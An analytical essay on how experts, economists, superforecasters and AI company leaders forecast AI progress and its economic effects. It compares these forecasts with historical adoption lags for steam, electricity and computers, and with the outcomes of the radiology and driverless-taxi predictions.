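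The 76 industry respondents came from a much broader group than the staff of frontier companies. Only 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia, the five companies that the institute counts as leading. Another 21 worked for other large model developers or heavily funded AI companies, or had helped to build a leading model. The institute found the rest through published research, referrals and similar routes.

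The institute compared the four professions on every question where one answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, which *Introducing LEAP* describes as similar to what chance would produce. At the 5% threshold the institute used, chance would produce about 20. The 12 or so extra results are weak evidence of real differences, because the same people's answers are used in many of the comparisons, so one unusual group of respondents could produce several significant results.

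This counts against the popular idea that economists are sceptics and AI workers are enthusiasts. It is much weaker evidence about the 20 people at the leading companies. Even if all 20 expected more progress on some question than any of the other 56 industry respondents, the median for the whole group would move only from the middle of those 56 to about two-thirds of the way up. When opinions vary widely, a test on groups of this size could easily miss such a shift.

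Opinions on the panel vary widely. A quarter of the experts saw at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous mathematical problems. Another quarter put the chance at 30% or less. Across all the questions where they could measure it, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing a respondent's profession helps little in predicting which side of these disagreements they will take.

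### Adoption forecasts and the leaders' statements

Experts differed more from the other groups than from one another, and some of the wider gaps were in forecasts of adoption. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The public expected 12% and superforecasters 8%. If experts in general are too hopeful about how fast people adopt new technology, their forecast should turn out too high, but we won't know for another four years.

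The median expert also expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public expected 10%. As in the 2025 survey, the organisers gave respondents an outdated starting figure, in this case 2%. Murphy and colleagues later used a rough revised estimate of 4.1% for November 2024, with a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. The experts forecast 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction market based on the LEAP question. If the revised estimate is right, the share had reached the experts' 2025 level before they made the forecast. Respondents who knew of that estimate would probably have given higher numbers.

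The panel's median forecasts are far from company leaders' public statements. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued. *Introducing LEAP* contrasts this with Amodei's warning of 10% to 20% unemployment and Elon Musk's agreement with the claim that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030.

Leaders' forecasts for human-level AI are about two decades earlier than the panel's. Several leaders have predicted that AI will match or surpass people, giving dates between 2026 and 2029. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a system that outperforms a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100, and in that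 case expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Part of the gap comes from the definition, since a leader who speaks of human-level AI may not mean a system that can do every office job or meet a particular price.

LEAP's launch post originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI that outcompetes any software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The figure was widely repeated, but readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. The answers are expected shares of the vote, not probabilities. Someone sure that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, while believing there was almost no chance of a majority choosing it. The institute corrected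 the wording in November 2025.

### Panel forecasts that events have overtaken

Most of LEAP's questions have deadlines in 2027, 2030 or 2040. Events have already caught up with at least three of its capability forecasts.

| Question | Median expert forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
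| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |

The clearest miss was in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the score that the median expert expected at the end of 2030 was reached within weeks. However, a reader noted that the test had only 15 problems, so OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five.

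The forecast of 3.4 hours for METR's figure is less clearly wrong, because it could still have turned out right if progress had stopped in May, though that was never likely. The best model had managed 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model doubled that before the survey closed three weeks later. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by December and the public expected 3, which the preview had already reached.

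On the Millennium Prize question, the median forecasts would earn Brier scores of 0.81 for 2027 and 0.64 for 2030 if Navier–Stokes resolves it as yes, both far worse than answering 50%. The prize rules require at least two years to pass after publication, and many people with low forecasts cited this delay as a reason 2027 or 2030 was too soon. If the question requires the prize to be awarded, they were right about 2027 but not 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), others expected AI to fail at the mathematics because they doubted that current systems could produce the new concepts such a problem needed, and several thought that entirely new architectures would be necessary.

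In one case from the same survey, an AI company's leader was much closer to being right than an outside authority. Many respondents with high forecasts cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was very far from being able to say "anything serious" about any of them. The problem DeepMind was working on turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI's agents solved it first, about two months after the year and a half ended.

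Ordinary industry respondents had no such advantage. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers on the Millennium Prize question. If Navier–Stokes counts, they all underestimated AI. Experts and superforecasters had also both far underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament. Groups may agree because they reached the same sound conclusion, or because they read the same articles or extended the same trend.

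In all three of these forecasts, the panel underestimated progress or was on course to. But the forecasts concern capabilities, so they aren't evidence of whether experts overestimate AI's effects on society. The panel's expectations of those effects have been rising. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards rank at 7 on this scale and electricity at 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters had reached the experts' 2025 average, though it was still too early to know which group was right.

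### Economic growth under three scenarios

The second project asked about the economy in more detail. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They gave respondents three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
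- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

Respondents estimated the probability that each scenario would best match 2030. They also forecast economic growth, both under each scenario and given their own expectations about AI. The instructions stressed that the scenarios described AI's capabilities, and that laws, habits or technical difficulties might delay the use of those capabilities. The table shows the average probability of rapid progress and the median forecasts of annual US GDP growth. "AI experts" are the industry and policy respondents together.

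| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth, 2025–2029 | The same, if progress is rapid | Growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups' forecasts for the rest of this decade are almost the same. They gave similar odds of rapid AI progress and expected economic growth of 2.4% or 2.5% a year. That is barely above the recent average, even though most of them also expected AI to improve a great deal. The average economist saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress. In their written explanations, economists most often said that new technologies take a long time to spread and raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations,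 trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

The groups' forecasts begin to differ in the late 2040s, mainly when they assume rapid progress. An economy doubles in about 20 years if it grows by 3.5% a year, and in about 13 if it grows by 5.3%. Even so, the median AI expert predicted growth far below the roughly 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

This gap is unlikely to be an accident, because two samples showed a difference of about two percentage points. In the first, the margins of error around the medians overlap, running from 3.5% to 7.0% for the AI experts and from 3.0% to 4.0% for the economists. The AI experts also disagreed sharply among themselves, with a quarter expecting growth of about 3% or less and another quarter expecting 10% or more. But the gap appeared again in February 2026, when LEAP gave its own panel a shorter version of the survey. Assuming rapid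 progress, 54 economists gave a median growth forecast of 4.0% for the late 2040s, and 126 industry and policy respondents gave 6.0%.

However, this difference may not be between economists and AI company employees. Karger and colleagues combine industry and policy respondents in most of their analyses, so the higher forecast could come mainly from think-tank researchers. Only 27 respondents were from industry, which is a small sample even if they all agreed with the higher forecast.

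The other answers suggest that the two groups disagree more about AI's effects than about how widely people will use it. Assuming rapid progress, economists expected generative AI to assist with 62% of working hours in 2050, and AI experts expected 60%. (Superforecasters expected only 33%.) But the AI experts expected this use to have larger effects, both good and bad. They forecast unemployment of 8% in 2050, while economists forecast 6%, and they expected workers to receive 40% of the economy's output instead of 45%. Although they expected faster growth, they also expected the typical household to have a lower income, $95,000 instead of $100,000.

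### Disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Two people may forecast different growth rates because they disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI would do to growth. Karger and colleagues separate these possibilities with a variance decomposition, which splits the spread of the forecasts into percentage shares.

They asked each respondent for low, middle and high estimates, and turned these into a probability distribution. Someone whose distribution is wide is uncertain, and two people whose distributions are centred on different values disagree. They then combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one, and separated the spread within each scenario from the spread that comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. The results for economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029 were as follows.

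| Source of the spread | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| What growth will be, given a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in economists' growth forecasts is individual uncertainty. The typical economist thinks a wide range of growth rates is possible at any given level of AI capability. The rest is disagreement between economists, almost all of it about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI. The same pattern holds for AI experts, and for other outcomes such as employment and inequality.

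The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he wrote that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, people who expect AI to transform the economy and people who expect a modest boost mostly accept the same economic logic but have different kinds of AI in mind. Much of the published work fits this description. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's contribution is among the lowest, considered the near-term uses of AI that he thought were realistic. The theorists who describe explosive growth assume machines that can replace people in both production and research.

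The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the decomposition depends on how much respondents expect the scenarios to affect growth. The economists disagreed about the arrival of powerful AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario less than about a 7% chance, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But they thought rapid progress would raise growth by less than one percentage point by 2030, so this disagreement could hardly affect their growth forecasts.

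The study's appendix gives an invented example of two forecasters. One expects 8% growth if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, and gives rapid progress a 40% chance. The other expects 6% and 2.4% in the same two cases, and gives rapid progress a 10% chance. Their disagreement about whether rapid progress will happen accounts for 11% of the spread, while their disagreement about its effects accounts for 3%. So Cunningham's explanation could be right about the most extreme public forecasts even if the decomposition is right about the people in this survey. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed the industry's most extreme believers in rapid progress.

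They also point out that people may have understood the scenarios differently. Each scenario combined office work with robotics, so a respondent who pictured excellent software but clumsy robots would reasonably forecast less growth than one who pictured both working well. The method would count this disagreement about AI as one about economics. Combining the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect, but probably a small one, since the economists' median growth forecasts for the two differed by only 0.6 percentage points.

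### Who answered, and what they saw

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The response rate from industry was lower still, with 30 people finishing after roughly 2,200 invitations. About four-fifths of those invitations went to staff at AI companies chosen because they had raised a lot of money, whether or not they built frontier models. The survey paid experts $100 an hour, which is unlikely to attract a senior researcher at a company rushing to release its next model. Those who took part may have been unusually patient or interested in forecasting, and it is hard to guess which way that might have biased the results.

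The economists who took part were not typical either. They were younger, less often cited and more often European than the invited group as a whole, and only two came from the study's list of well-known names. The researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups to correct for experience and location, which made little difference. They could not correct for interest in AI. Economists who found the subject dull may have declined, which would make the profession look closer to the AI industry than it is. The participating economists' growth forecast of 2.5% for 2025–2029 was higher than eight of nine comparable forecasts from governments, banks and other institutions, most of which were close to 2%.

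The survey also showed every respondent the same charts of past data, displayed prominently next to each question. Karger and colleagues suggest that this may have kept forecasts too close to historical values. If so, it would also have brought the groups' forecasts closer together. For example, an engineer who expects explosive economic growth may still hesitate to enter 15% next to a chart showing that growth has stayed below 5% for decades.

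The study's first main forecasts can be checked in 2030. Karger and colleagues intend to use them to find out whether AI experts or economists better predicted AI's effects on the economy.

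## How long did earlier technologies take to change the economy?

Economists in that survey expected AI's effects to take time, and the best-known precedent for such a delay is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), when his colleagues were puzzled that computers had filled offices without any visible gain in productivity. David pointed out that electric power had also brought little gain at first. About forty years passed between the first power stations and a surge in factory productivity.

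### Electric motors in the factory

Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881 to supply electric light, and factories probably began to drive machines with electricity in 1883. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes factories of the time, in which a steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the work.

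At first, factory owners replaced only the engine, using a large electric motor to turn the same shafts. In the 1890s some began to use "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. The last step was "unit drive", with a separate motor on every machine. The shares below come from Devine's data, except the 1904 figure, which is from David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

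| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Typical use of motors |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% | Turning the old shafts |
| 1899 | under 5% | Old shafts, with group drive in some new factories |
| 1904 | 11% | Group drive |
| 1909 | 25% | Group drive |
| 1919 | 53% | Group drive, with unit drive spreading fast |
| 1929 | 78% | Unit drive |

Saving energy was a weak reason to switch. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but energy for the machines made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1% of the total.

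The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. With a motor on each machine, owners could place them in the order of the work, run cranes where the belts had been and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric drive often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Engineers therefore knew about the main benefit about twenty years before it appeared in national statistics.

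David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, blame the delay largely on old factories that still worked. An owner who had already paid for a steam-powered plant could seldom justify scrapping it. Suitable machines were also scarce because toolmakers had designed theirs for belts, and in 1904 one engineer was still calling for a complete redesign. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, since each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Factories also still generated most of the power for their motors themselves in 1909, and utilities' prices did not fall sharply until after about 1914.

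Total factor productivity, which measures output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing in the three decades before 1919, and by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. In his 1990 paper, David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of motors inside factories.

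Other things changed in the same decade, however. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe had ended and that hourly wages, adjusted for prices, were 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Higher wages gave employers a reason to use labour more efficiently, and good conditions for investment helped them build new plants. Henry Ford's assembly line was also spreading. So part of the forty-year delay was due to conditions that had little to do with electricity, and the surge might have come earlier or later if those conditions had been different.

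Electrical engineers and salesmen were in much the same position then as AI company staff are now. They expected change too soon and underestimated its benefits. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that factories would "soon" put separate motors on even very small machines, but unit drive became the norm only in the 1920s. Salesmen had promised savings on coal, but an engineer at one motor manufacturer admitted that customers then found other savings, which did far more to drive demand.

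### Computers

The economist Robert Solow started the argument about computers in 1987, when he wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." At the time, computers still provided a small share of the services American businesses got from their equipment: 0.56% in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990, according to estimates that David cites. By this measure, computers had spread through the economy by the late 1980s about as far as electricity had spread through manufacturing by the start of the twentieth century.

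Firms also used many of the new machines in old ways. They often made personal computers imitate the terminals of a central mainframe, much as factories had first used electric motors to turn shafts built for steam engines. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, because employees had to learn each new program and somebody had to maintain the network, keep backups and answer questions.

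Productivity growth slowed before it picked up. Output per hour in private American businesses outside farming grew by about 3.1% a year between 1950 and 1972, 1.3% between 1972 and 1988, and 0.8% between 1988 and 1996. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2000 that productivity growth had risen by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. They attributed two-thirds of the rise to the production and use of information technology. The US National Academies, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), likewise attribute the surge, which they date from 1995 to 2004, to industries that make computing and communications technology or use it heavily.

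This surge was narrower than that of the 1920s. Almost all the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity between 1987 and 2019 came from one industry, computers and electronics. The surge was also brief. Growth in output per hour slowed every year from 2002 to 2006, before the financial crisis, and remained weak while smartphones and cloud computing spread.

Economists took years to agree that productivity growth had picked up. In 1997, two years into the surge, Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt warned that the growing pains of computerisation might continue for a long time. In January 2000, David wrote that even optimistic academic economists were still waiting to see whether the improvement would last. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had been bolder in 1996, calling the changes perhaps a once-in-a-century event. Early productivity figures for AI could be just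 as hard to interpret.

### Steam, and adoption around the world

Steam power took longer than either. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention. By then, engineers had developed high-pressure engines much better than Watt's.

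Steam power spread slowly in large part because the early engines weren't good enough. The need to reorganise factories can't explain much of the delay. Devine notes that a steam engine turned the same kind of shafts as a water wheel, so an owner could switch without redesigning the building. Owners chose between the two mainly on cost and on whether a site had reliable water. Much of steam's lag was therefore a delay in capability rather than in diffusion, which is similar to Patel's view of AI's slow adoption.

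The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied a much larger sample in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

The 45-year figure is the average time until a technology first comes into use in a country, and most of its effects come later. The average includes many poor countries, so it is a bad guide to how quickly an American firm will buy something an American laboratory has just invented. The apparent shortening of the lag may be partly an illusion, because in 2010 nobody could yet have observed a 45-year lag for a technology invented in the 1980s.

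In the United States, recent technologies have spread at similar speeds. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* compares personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Each reached 40% to 50% of workers within about ten years of its first mass-market product, and generative AI has so far spread somewhat faster. The comparison is rough because the data measure different things for each technology. Arnon counts everyone employed by a firm that uses cloud computing, but treats an industry as having adopted smartphones once 2% of its job advertisements mention them.

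### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may come from how statisticians measure productivity. Electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy can use them. To benefit from them, firms have to spend heavily not only on equipment but also on training staff, writing new procedures and teaching customers to order in new ways. This work has lasting value, but national accounts mostly don't count it as investment.

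*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how omitting firms' investment in reorganisation distorts productivity statistics. While firms are reorganising, they seem to need more labour and capital for the same output, so measured productivity is too low. Once the reorganisation raises output, measured productivity is too high, because the statistics ignore the earlier investment that made the extra output possible. A graph of the error first dips and then rises, like the letter J.

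Imagine a firm with 100 workers who together produce $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work around a new technology. Their effort is worth $1 million a year. The new methods then bring in an extra $400,000 a year for five years before becoming obsolete. These gains exactly repay the $2 million if we ignore interest.

| | Before | Years 1–2 | Years 3–7 | Afterwards |
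|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output per year | $10 million | $9 million | $10.4 million | $10 million |
| Unmeasured investment per year | 0 | $1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Output due to the earlier investment | 0 | 0 | $0.4 million | 0 |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $104,000 | $100,000 |
| Output per worker, correctly counted | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The last row adds the unmeasured investment to output and subtracts the return on it. The firm's true productivity never changes, yet the official figure falls by 10% and then rises to 4% above its old level. A rise after a dip therefore does not by itself prove that a technology has made a firm more productive. A useful technology would add a real gain to this pattern.

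For growth rates across a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula that, for one type of equipment, comes to:

**missed growth = (m − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital)**

Here *m* is the full value of each dollar of new equipment, including the unmeasured spending that goes with it, and *s* is the equipment's share of measured output. Suppose every dollar of equipment requires two more dollars of training and reorganisation, so *m* is 3, and firms spend 2% of output on the equipment. If this investment is growing by 30% a year and the stock of capital by 10%, official figures understate annual growth by 2 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.8 percentage points. If investment growth later falls to 5% while the stock is growing by 15%, official figures overstate growth by 0.4 points. The error disappears once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate, even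 if the unmeasured spending is still large.

The dip can last a long time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the true level of US total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, so official statistics missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year in between. The gap was still widening more than thirty years after firms began buying personal computers. In the version published in 2021, they attribute the 2017 gap to unmeasured investment connected with computer hardware and software.

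Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer the unmeasured investment from how much more investors will pay for companies that have spent heavily on technology. If investors overvalue those companies, the method will count some of the excess as investment in training and reorganisation. This is a serious weakness when applying the method to AI companies during a boom.

In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought AI was only beginning to affect economic figures. They used an estimate that companies invested $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016. Unmeasured spending on AI would have had to be roughly three to four times that amount to explain the whole gap between recent US economic growth and growth before the financial crisis. They found that plausible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when companies were investing far less in AI.

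Productivity growth would also be weak if a technology were disappointing. David listed three explanations that economists gave for the computer puzzle: the statistics might be missing real gains, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the transition might be slow. Weak growth fits all three, so the J-curve can explain why AI's effects are hard to see but can't show that large effects are on the way.

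### The choice of dates

How long a technology took to change the economy depends on which events mark the start and end. The last column of the table gives the number of years from each possible starting event to when the technology first clearly affected national productivity.

| Technology | Capability date | First broad use | First clear aggregate effect | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
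| Steam, Britain | 1712: Newcomen's pumping engine | About 1830: as much power as water | After 1830 | at least 118 |
| | 1769: Watt's patent | | | at least 61 |
| Factory electricity, US | 1881: first central power stations | 1919: half of machine power | 1919–1929 | 38 |
| | 1903: main parts of a universal supply system exist | | | 16 |
| Computers, US | 1951: first American commercial computer | Early 1990s: 40% to 50% of workers | 1995–2004 | 44 |
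| | 1971: microprocessor | | | 24 |
| | 1981: IBM's personal computer | | | 14 |

Computers took 44 years to change the economy if the count starts in 1951 and 14 years if it starts in 1981, which makes them either slower or faster than electricity. Neither count is wrong, but the first includes thirty years of technical progress in the diffusion lag, since the computers of 1951 could not do what a desktop machine did in 1981.

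The length of the lag depends just as much on which effect is measured. Edison was selling electric power by 1882, so the lag from the first power station to revenue was about a year, compared with 38 years to the productivity surge. For steam, the lag from Watt's patent was about 60 years to its first effect and about 100 to its greatest. A forecaster who assumes a single arrival date for AI could therefore be right about AI companies' sales but decades too early about productivity.

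### What past lags imply for AI

If the count for AI starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the lags for computers and electricity would put the first clear effect on national productivity somewhere between 2036 and 2066. That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast. But a clear effect by 2030 would mean a lag of about eight years, which is shorter than any in the table. Starting the count earlier, for example with the advances in neural networks around 2012, would make a prediction of 2030 look less extreme.

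Arnon uses the history of adoption more directly, by assuming that AI will spread much as earlier digital technologies did. In this projection, generative AI added 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity growth in 2025 and will add the most, about 0.2 points, in 2032. These figures partly reflect Arnon's assumptions that AI will follow the timing of earlier technologies and that firms will eventually find it worthwhile to automate 23% of the tasks AI could take over, so the projection can't test whether AI will break the pattern. Even if the projection is right, a gain of 0.2 points would be hard to detect because productivity growth varies by much more than that from year to year.

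Three cases are a small sample, and historians chose them because they eventually transformed the economy. Technologies that enthusiasts wrongly expected to do the same have no lag to measure, so the sample omits them and makes past enthusiasm look better founded than it was. The selection may also make lags look too long. A technology that fits easily into existing work can spread in a few years, but historians have less reason to study it as a great transformation. There is also no agreed list of general-purpose technologies. Some lists include lasers and the factory system, and David and Wright worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand".

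A past lag is evidence about AI only if its causes still apply, and several causes of the lag with electricity don't. Factory owners had to wait for old buildings to wear out, for toolmakers to redesign their machines and for utilities to supply cheap power. An office that already has computers can start using a chatbot within a day. The National Academies note that much of the data storage and computing power that businesses need for AI is already in place. But factory owners also had to realise that electricity could do more than turn shafts, and then work out a better way to organise production. Firms likewise have to learn what AI can do and reorganise their work around it, unless AI can do much of this for them.

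History can still be a useful guide when a new technology improves faster than earlier ones did. The economist Jack Triplett argued in 1998 that comparing computers with electricity was of little use because computer prices were falling so much faster. David replied that electricity prices fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 6.8% a year over the following decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. By one estimate, the price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993. More importantly, he argued, the speed of the change depended on how easily firms could alter everything else about production. If he was right, rapid improvement in AI models will shorten the lag only where the models' limitations are holding firms back.

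David thought his comparison showed that in 1990 it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a productivity surge had to follow or when it would come. He also described a typical mistake of enthusiasts, which he called "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age. They see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead, and when progress disappoints, other people wrongly dismiss the technology. People often describe AI insiders in a similar way. Dunn's forecast about electric motors fits the description, but a few old remarks can't show how common the mistake was. Finding that out requires predictions with dates, made by people who knew the technology well.

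## What happened to the forecasts for radiology and self-driving cars?

Two sets of AI predictions fit that description and are old enough to check. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern neural networks, predicted that AI would soon outperform radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Around the same time, company leaders began to promise driverless taxis within a few years. The predictions failed for different reasons, though sceptics often cite them together.

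### Hinton's prediction

Hinton made his forecast at a conference on machine learning and business, which Data Skeptic identifies as the 2016 meeting of Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. He worked at Google as well as the University of Toronto, so he was an insider, though not a company leader. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, then added, as The New Republic quotes him, "It might be 10 years". His first deadline therefore fell in 2021 and his second in late 2026.

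The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton was extraordinarily confident. Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers, were on stage and did not object.

Hinton's statement combined a capability forecast, that software would outperform radiologists, with advice to stop training them. The advice also depended on an unstated impact forecast. An American doctor who started training in radiology in 2016 would have finished in about 2021 and could expect to work into the 2050s, so stopping the training made sense only if hospitals would need far fewer radiologists soon after the software was good enough.

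### Radiology since 2016

Software caught up with radiologists on one narrow task almost at once. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a model released in 2017 that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. The model was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, was free, and ran on an ordinary graphics card. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, according to Slashdot's summary of the article.

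The same summary gives two reasons for caution about those successes. Models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used at a different hospital, where the scanners and patients may differ from those in the training data, and only 48% of radiologists used AI at all. A later opinion piece, AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, still put the share at roughly half.

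Meanwhile, demand for radiologists rose to a record. American hospitals offered 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Average pay reached $520,000, up 48% since 2015, or about 9% after inflation of roughly 36%. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The Mayo Clinic may be unusual, but Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* also describes steady growth in the profession as a whole. The American College of Radiology expects the national supply to grow by another 26% over 30 years.

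The often-cited fact that radiologists do much more than read images can explain why the profession would survive good software, but not why it has grown. Reading takes up 36% of their time, according to Slashdot, and most of the rest goes on talking to patients, teaching and administration. If software took over all the reading, 64% of the staff could do the same work, and a loss of jobs on that scale would have been obvious. Hospitals would need to scan 56% more patients to keep everyone busy.

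It has grown partly because software has not taken over the reading. Most models detect only one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is there. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, told Knowable Magazine that even a model that is more reliable than a skilled radiologist on average will make some mistakes that a person would not. If a radiologist must check every answer, the software saves much less time.

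Liability and payment rules also keep a doctor involved. A hospital that let software read scans alone would risk being liable for the software's errors, and American insurers generally pay for an interpretation only if a doctor provides it. An ageing population also needs more scans. Faster reading can add to this demand, because doctors order more scans when results come back sooner.

In 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He also said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In admitting the timing error, he conceded the critics' main point, that insiders expect effects too soon. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together, and told the New York Times that AI was making radiologists "a whole lot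 more efficient", according to The Decoder.

### Promises of driverless taxis

Like the leaders of frontier AI companies, the leaders of car companies saw the technology before the public did and needed investors to believe in it. Elon Musk of Tesla later founded an AI company. The table compares four of the best-known promises with what was on the road in the promised year.

| Promise | Promised year | What was on the road |
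|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2019: Tesla robotaxis, with approval from regulators in at least some places | 2020 | No Tesla robotaxis; Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service in Phoenix |
| Mark Fields, chief executive of Ford, August 2016: a mass-produced car with no steering wheel, working as a taxi | 2021 | No such car from Ford; Waymo still in Phoenix only |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, September 2016: most Lyft rides in driverless cars | 2021 | Human drivers on almost all Lyft rides |
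| Waymo, March 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for a million trips a day | about 2022 | Waymo in Phoenix and San Francisco, with about 10,000 rides a week the following May |

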